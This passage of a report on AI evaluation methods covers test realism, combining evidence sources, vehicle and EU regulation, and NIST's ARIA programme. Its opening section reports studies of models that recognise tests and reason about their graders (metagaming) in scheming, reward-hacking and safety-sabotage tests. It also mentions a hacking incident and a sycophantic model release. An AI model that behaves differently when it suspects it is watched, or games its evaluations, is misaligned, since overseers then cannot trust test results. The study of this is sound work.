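### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make test results a poor predictor of real use, because a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test will behave differently with real users, whose requests don't look like tests.

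Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 could recognize tests by giving a fresh copy the complete record of an earlier run and asking whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. They followed the approach of Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), who found that large language models often know when they are being evaluated. Other monitors checked the original run's reasoning for explicit statements that it was a test, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the work will be overseen or judged.

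| Source of the run | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning states it is a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, programming | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
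| AIME, mathematics | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The copy gave similar results on two other private benchmarks, labelling at least 98.9% of runs as tests. It relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME run as a test when asked, but this never appeared in its reasoning during those runs. The 26.8% for scheming comes mainly from one large set of tasks about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the figure was 43.7%. The figure was below 5% in most of the other scheming tests.

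Neither measure shows that the model acted differently. To estimate whether it did, Williams and colleagues had monitors read the reasoning and actions together and rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations and 0.05 in replayed ones. This suggests that awareness strongly affects the model's decisions in some tests. But the monitors inferred the effect from what the model wrote, and a model may write about its grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

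Stronger evidence requires changing what the model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic came close to this when it replayed its Mythos 5 hacking incident. Stronger signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did, but telling it plainly that the internet was real stopped it from taking its original route.

The support company could run a better-controlled experiment by writing two versions of each of 1,000 invalid refund requests, one with signs of a test, such as an address on "Example Street", and one with ordinary details. The signs must not affect whether the refund is valid. If the agent granted 2% of the first version and 5% of the second, the 3-point difference would exceed its margin of error of about 1.6 points, and the company could conclude that the signs had changed the agent's behaviour.

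To see how much this could distort a result, let a be the share of test conversations that the agent recognises as tests. Its failure rate on the test is then

$$f_{\text{test}} = a\,f_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,f_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose the agent grants 1% of invalid requests when it suspects a test and 6% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 60% of test conversations, the company will measure a rate of 3%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, the rate in real use will be 5.75%.

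Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In some of the harmful runs of Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking incident, for example, the model may have treated the task as a game and done things it might not do to a real company.

### Making designed tasks more realistic

An evaluator can reduce a model's awareness of being tested by starting from real material. Replayed conversations look real mainly because real users wrote most of them. For designed tasks, the evaluator can run a detector on both test cases and real cases, then remove the signs of testing listed in its output. The evaluator should then repeat the comparison with a second detector that wasn't used in the editing.

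Judges of realism also need checking. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used several methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars on clear days. Three AI models judged whether each result was convincing and whether the rest of the scene was unchanged. These judges accepted pictures from the best image-editing model about 3.6 times as often as those from the best traditional software, though night scenes remained difficult.

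The same judges also assessed real photographs of bad weather and rejected some of them. Their acceptance rate for these photographs is a realistic ceiling for edited pictures. The leading methods matched or exceeded that rate for most conditions. Exceeding it is a warning sign, because it may mean that the edited pictures match the judges' criteria for fog more closely than real photographs do. Ruck and colleagues didn't compare the judges with people. Evaluators also need to know whether a driving system makes the same mistakes in edited fog as in real fog, and the results don't show this.

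### When no field data exist

A company releasing its first agent has no results from real use to compare with its test results. It can look for a similar system that has both, but a test that predicts real use well for one product may not do so for another. It can also include whatever parts of real use are available, such as human users. Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend testing with a varied group of real users before any public release in healthcare. For the support agent, a test with even 50 people playing customers would show whether people leave out information that simulated customers always supply.

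The company should also vary the assumptions it can't check. It could run the test with simulated customers who explain everything, customers who forget their order numbers and customers who give up after two messages. If one version of the agent does better with all three kinds, the choice of version doesn't depend on which kind is most realistic. If the failure rate ranges from 2% to 9% across the three, the company should report that range instead of an average.

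Finally, the company can write down a forecast and check it with a silent trial or a small staged release. Suppose it expects the agent to give a wrong answer in 3% of conversations. It should then see 15 failures on average in the first 500 real conversations, usually between 8 and 23. If it sees 30, the test has missed something, and the company should find out what before it widens the release.

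## Choosing and combining the sources

An evaluator can choose among the sources by asking six questions in a fixed order. Questions about harm and missing data come early because they can rule out a source regardless of its cost or how quickly it gives results.

### Six questions in order

1. What claim must the test support? An average over real use, such as the support agent's accuracy, requires cases in their real proportions, which favours operation or a sample of the log. Designed tasks are better for finding out why the agent fails, or whether a fraudster can fool it at all. A comparison of two versions is cheapest when both attempt the same cases, as they can in a replay or a testbed. If the claim is about people, for example that the agent saves customers time, the test must include people.

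2. What is the worst outcome of one failed case, and can anyone undo it? The support company can absorb a wrongful refund of $400, so it can test in live operation once safer tests have ruled out a terrible agent. Nobody can take back a wrong dose of a drug. For a system that recommends doses, the evaluator should rely on testbeds, replays and silent trials until they stop revealing failures, and then have a clinician approve every dose when live testing begins.

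3. Does a usage distribution exist yet? If the system is already in use, a sample of its log is the cheapest way to get realistic cases. For a new ability such as cancelling orders, the company has to design the tasks first, then offer the ability to a few customers, partly to learn what they ask for.

4. How rare is the failure? A few hundred sampled tasks will usually reveal a failure that happens once in 100 cases. For a failure that happens once in 10,000, the evaluator needs heavy live traffic or a sample weighted towards risky cases. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations would take this company 15 months of perfect operation. In that case it should use designed tasks to look for the failure directly, and add a safeguard that engineers can check separately, such as a limit on refunds in the payment service.

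5. Can somebody grade the result? Sampled tasks and replay work well when existing records settle the answer, as delivery records often do for refunds. If the answer emerges only later, such as whether a repair lasted, the evaluator has to follow real cases in operation. When experts disagree about what the right answer is, designed tasks can at least show how the system handles clear cases.

6. When does the company need the answer? It can rerun an existing designed set or a replay within days, while a staged release may take weeks. If the developer replaces the model every few months, repeatable tests are more useful than a year-long trial, perhaps alongside a small permanent experiment with real customers.

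The choice also depends on the stage of development. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, recommend red teaming early to find out where a system fails, and benchmarks later, once its developers know what they need to measure.

The table compares the sources, assuming that replays and testbeds have no connection to live services.

| | Operation | Replay | Sampled tasks | Designed tasks |
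|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a failure | Falls on real people | None, apart from privacy risks | None, apart from privacy risks | None |
| Cost per case | Grading, plus the damage from mistakes | Model fees and grading | Cleaning, model fees and grading | High to write, low to rerun |
| Realism | Highest | Real requests, but users can't react | Real requests, minus those nobody can grade | Depends on the designer |
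| Control | Low, though random assignment helps | Same inputs for every version | Same inputs for every version | Highest |
| Coverage of rare events | Good only with heavy traffic | Only events in the log | Only events in the records | Any event the designer thinks of |
| Repeatability | Low | High until the log is out of date | High until the sample is out of date | High |
| Access for outsiders | Rare without the operator's help | Mostly limited to public conversations | Public catalogues and collections | Open to anyone who can use the system |

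For wrongful refunds, the first question favours real use and the fourth favours heavy traffic, but the second favours starting somewhere safer. The company therefore needs to combine sources, and it makes sense to start with the tests that can do the least damage.

### A plan for 10,000 graded conversations

Suppose the company wants to replace the support agent with a version built on a new model. It can grade up to 10,000 conversations, which would take about 670 hours at four minutes each. Checking the payment log to see which conversations led to a refund takes almost no time, so these checks don't count towards the limit.

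| Step | Conversations graded | Result that stops the step |
|---|---|---|
| Designed refund cases | 1,000 | The new version grants 10% of invalid requests, or makes one unacceptable mistake |
| Logged sample | 2,000 | Two reviewers disagree on more than 4% of conversations |
| Replay | 1,500 | The new version gives at least 13 more wrong replies than the current one |
| Silent trial | 850 | The new version drafts a third wrongful refund |
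| Staged release | 4,650 | The new version pays a third wrongful refund, or is clearly less accurate than the current one |

The designed cases are 500 pairs, each with a refund request that policy allows and a nearly identical one that it forbids. The evaluator runs them in a testbed after confirming that nothing in it can reach a live service. The agent will receive about 200 invalid requests a month and may wrongly refund at most 20, so in the test it may grant at most 10% of the forbidden requests. Designed requests will probably be harder than real ones, which makes 10% a strict limit here, but repairs take the least effort at this stage.

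The company runs 300 pairs first and stops if the new version grants 30 of the invalid requests. The developers then repair the new version and test it on the other 200 pairs, which they haven't seen. If the company finds no problem with the first 300 pairs, it uses the other 200 as a second check.

Some mistakes should stop the test the first time they happen. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable no matter how well the system does overall, and to keep fixing and retesting until those failures no longer occur. For this agent, one such failure would be sending a customer's refund to a stranger's account.

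Next, reviewers grade 500 refund requests and 1,500 other conversations, drawn at random from the current version's log for last month. Weighting the two groups by their shares of real traffic gives the current version's failure rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. Two reviewers independently grade the first 200 conversations. The current version gives a wrong answer in about 4% of conversations, so if the reviewers disagree more often than that, the company should rewrite the grading rule before going on.

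The evaluator can also use the log to check the 10% limit. If 10 of the 500 refund requests are invalid, the true share is probably between 1% and 3.6%, or 100 to 360 invalid requests a month. With 360, the agent would have to grant fewer than 6% of them to stay within 20 wrongful refunds. The evaluator should then look again at the results of the designed cases.

For the replay, the new version writes one reply in each of 1,500 conversations from the logged sample, including all 500 refund requests. The evaluator randomly picks the point in each conversation where the new version replies. Reviewers have already graded the current version's reply at that point, so they only need to grade the new one. If each failed conversation contains one wrong reply, about 21 of the current version's replies at these points will be wrong. An equally good new version would give at least 13 more wrong replies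 than the current version only about 3% of the time.

The silent trial lasts two and a half days, during which the company receives about 17,000 conversations, including 850 refund requests. The new version can read live order records but can't change anything, and it drafts its own decision whenever the current version decides on a refund. It fails if it drafts three or more wrongful refunds. A version that grants every request would draft about 17, while one whose wrongful refund rate is a fifth of the owner's limit has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching three. The trial can therefore screen out bad versions, but a version exactly at the limit has a 76% chance of passing, so a pass doesn't show that the new version meets the limit.

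The staged release can test the failure rate that the earlier steps predict, which the evaluator writes down beforehand. The company randomly assigns 5% of customers to the new version for a week, 25% for the next two weeks and 50% for another 11 days, which gives about 63,000 conversations. Reviewers grade all of the roughly 3,150 refund requests and 1,500 other conversations chosen at random.

Two or fewer wrongful refunds in 63,000 conversations would support the owner's claim with 95% confidence. If reviewers check refunds every day and the release stops at the third wrongful one, the company will have lost about $1,200. At the end, the company compares the new version's failure rate with the rate in the logged sample. If the new version's rate is more than 1.2 percentage points higher, the difference is probably not due to chance, and the company should keep the current version.

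If every step goes well, the owner will know the new version's accuracy to within about 0.8 points and have good evidence that wrongful refunds are below 1 in 10,000 conversations. The owner still won't know several things:

- A kind of failure that never appeared in the 63,000 conversations could still happen up to about nine times a month at full traffic.
- If reviewers notice only 70% of wrongful refunds, the result supports a limit of only 1 in 7,000 conversations. The company could estimate this share by mixing known wrongful refunds into the reviewers' work.
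- The logged sample and the staged release come from different months, so part of any difference in accuracy may come from what customers asked.
- Fraudsters had only a month to learn how the new version behaves.

After full release, the company can keep counting wrongful refunds. It should also repeat the designed cases and the replay whenever the underlying model changes.

### Automated vehicles at the United Nations

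Vehicle regulators use a similar combination for self-driving cars. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a method developed at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its five pillars are simulation, tests on a closed track, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring after release.

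The tests are based on scenarios, such as another car cutting in, that come from experts, crash records or recordings of everyday driving. Simulation can run many scenarios quickly and safely, while track and road tests check the simulator and cover what it leaves out. Companies seem to divide the work similarly. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) use simulation for large numbers of tests and for dangerous situations, tracks for tests with real sensors and vehicles, and public roads for situations that the simulator may not represent well enough.

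Op den Camp and de Gelder also explain how to combine the sources into one estimate of risk:

$$R = \sum_s E(s)\,P(\text{crash} \mid s)\,C(s)$$

Here E(s) is how often scenario s occurs per kilometre, P(crash | s) is the chance that the car crashes in it, and C(s) is the harm such a crash causes. Recordings of real driving provide E(s), and simulated tests provide the other two.

Suppose other cars cut in front of the test car twice every 1,000 kilometres, and it crashes in one of every million cut-ins. A pedestrian steps out once every 100,000 kilometres, and the car crashes in one of every 10,000 such cases. Cut-ins then lead to two crashes per billion kilometres, and pedestrians stepping out lead to one. If a crash with a pedestrian does ten times as much harm as a cut-in crash, pedestrians account for five-sixths of the risk.

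UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor their vehicles after release.

The forum added the same rules to two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under a 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals, so a car produced in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the version under the 1958 agreement as number 185.

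The date when the rules take effect is less clear. UN News said in June that they would take effect in about a month, but an official of the responsible UNECE working party told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The two dates may refer to different agreements. Regulators are already discussing changes, and GlobalAutoRegs lists papers from 2 October 2026 on a second phase of the testing and monitoring rules.

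The draft rules for the 1998 agreement set no quantitative performance requirements, such as a limit on crashes, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Instead, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

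A safety case can cover many different vehicles and kinds of evidence, but two authorities could disagree about the same one. UNECE says an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe early work on turning that standard into numbers, but only for keeping a safe distance on motorways. Waymo's comparison with average drivers, some of them drunk or distracted, would not by itself show that a vehicle meets the UNECE standard.

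### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's pilot with three levels of testing was part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The levels were model testing, in which the application answered a fixed list of prompts; red teaming, in which people tried to make it break its rules; and field testing. The table shows NIST's example scores for validity and reliability, where 10 is the highest risk.

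| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications because each had a different task. Within each application, though, the tests gave quite different results, and a different kind of test found the most risk in each one. An evaluator who ran only model testing would have given application A a quarter of its overall score. For application C, fixed prompts revealed more risk than deliberate attacks did. But NIST lists only eight of those prompts, including requests for nearly raw hamburgers and for a meal suitable for someone with coeliac disease, so the score of 6.30 may reflect those requests more than meal planning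 in general.

*Branching Out* (2025) describes how ARIA combines its measurements by taking the highest of the three scores as the overall score. This prevents two good results from hiding a bad one, but it tends to exaggerate risk when the scores are noisy. If all three true scores were 3 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.5, the highest would average about 3.4. Adding another kind of test can never lower the overall score, so an application that undergoes more kinds of tests will tend to look worse.

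Another difficulty is that the field-testing score for application B is the average of 3.58 from trained annotators who read the conversations and 5.00 from questionnaires the testers filled in. On the annotators' scores alone, red teaming would have been the riskiest level for this application, at 3.75. The testers may have noticed problems that the annotators missed, or they may have judged the same answers more harshly. NIST can't distinguish between these two explanations from the combined score.

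ARIA is a research programme. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says that it isn't designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes.

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for testing on real people before release and for monitoring afterwards. These rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants.

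Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox (a testing scheme that an authority supervises). The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority and get its approval, although in some countries 30 days without a reply counts as approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test.

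Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan.

An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Few providers will therefore have to monitor their systems under Article 72 before December 2027.

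The support agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because retail refunds aren't among the uses listed in the Act. Its owner could still adopt the rule about reversible decisions, for example by holding each refund above $200 for a day before paying it.

### Real use or controlled measurement

Researchers disagree about how much evaluation should move out of the laboratory. Schwartz and Waters want much more of it to study real use. They use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool's faults. Most model tests remove this variety as noise, but Schwartz and Waters argue that it can decide whether a deployment succeeds. For example, a correct answer may save no time if an employee spends an hour checking it. A manager can't tell from an 11% hallucination rate whether staff catch the errors or copy them into other documents.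 Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which AI tools increased employees' work and made it more fragmented, although an organisation looking only at capability scores might have expected them to save time.

Chowdhury and Kumar make a similar complaint about reliability. The coding agent Devin had impressive benchmark results in 2024, but people who tried it found that it worked unevenly and got stuck on complex problems. The example is weak evidence about newer agents, which are far more capable, but it shows that an agent can score well on a benchmark and still be unreliable. Chowdhury and Kumar run organisations that provide the kind of evaluations they recommend, so they have an interest in the outcome.

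The best argument for controlled measurement is that it shows what caused a result. Suppose one hospital reports that a model saves its doctors 10% of their time, and another reports 20% with a different model. The second model may be better, or the second hospital may have trained its staff better or started with more paperwork. Testing both models on the same tasks under the same conditions rules out these other explanations. Jabbour and colleagues, who favour more testing in real settings, accept that standard benchmarks allow reproducible experiments and fair comparisons. Choong and colleagues worry that evaluations tailored to one organisation may be impossible to compare with others, and note that nobody yet knows how similar two scenarios must be to compare them validly. Controlled tests can also take place before anyone is exposed to the system.

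The two sides are closer in practice than in their arguments. Schwartz and Waters are developing a test environment in which panels of remote participants do designed tasks as substitutes for high-stakes ones. The users are real but much of the work isn't, so this would not strictly count as a test in operation. Choong and colleagues base their controlled scenarios on real uses described by people in the industry.

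They disagree about how much results vary from one workplace to another, which researchers could measure by testing several models at several sites. If results differed by ten points between models but only two between sites, a central test would give most buyers the information they need. If the differences were reversed, each buyer would learn more from a trial with its own staff.

For ordinary products such as the support agent, additional money is probably better spent on real use. Few of the benchmarks that Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, so evidence about such tasks is scarcest. For abilities that could cause great harm, such as hacking, controlled tests should come first, because real use would reveal the danger only after the harm had happened.

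### When the sources disagree

Suppose the new version of the support agent grants 2% of invalid requests in the testbed but pays three wrongful refunds in its first 10,000 live conversations. Those conversations would contain about ten invalid requests, so the expected number of wrongful refunds at the testbed rate is 0.2. The chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

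The company should stop the release first, as its rule requires, and then look for the cause. The simplest explanations are that the two tests used different versions of the agent, different grading rules or different copies of the refund policy. The next possibility is that the log contains far more invalid requests than the company assumed, or more of the kinds that the agent handles badly. In that case, weighting the testbed results by the real mix of cases should remove most of the disagreement.

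If it doesn't, the evaluator can rebuild the three failed conversations in the testbed and run each one many times. If the agent fails there too, the designed set was missing this kind of request, and the evaluator should add some. If the agent passes, something in the live environment probably caused the failure. For instance, the courier's service may have timed out, and the agent may have taken the missing reply as proof that the parcel was lost.

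The opposite conflict is easier to misread. Suppose a forged email fools the agent in half of the testbed runs, but the staged release produces no losses from forged emails. The evaluator should count how many such emails customers sent. If 20 arrived and the agent rejected them all, the testbed version was probably more convincing than the real ones. If none arrived, the live result is no evidence of how the agent would handle one, and the company should fix the weakness before fraudsters find it.

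Averaging the conflicting results would be a mistake in both cases. An average makes sense when two sources estimate the same quantity and differ only by chance, like two random samples from the same month, and the evaluator can then give the more precise estimate more weight. When one source measures how the agent handles difficult fraud and the other measures how often customers lose or gain money, their average doesn't measure anything.

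Sometimes the company has to decide before anyone has explained why the results conflict. If a mistake would be harmful and hard to reverse, it should act on the worse result, even if that result is only the doubts of a few experienced testers. Some OpenAI testers had such doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it because the A/B test looked good. When mistakes are easy to reverse, the company can continue with a small share of customers and collect the cases that would settle the question.
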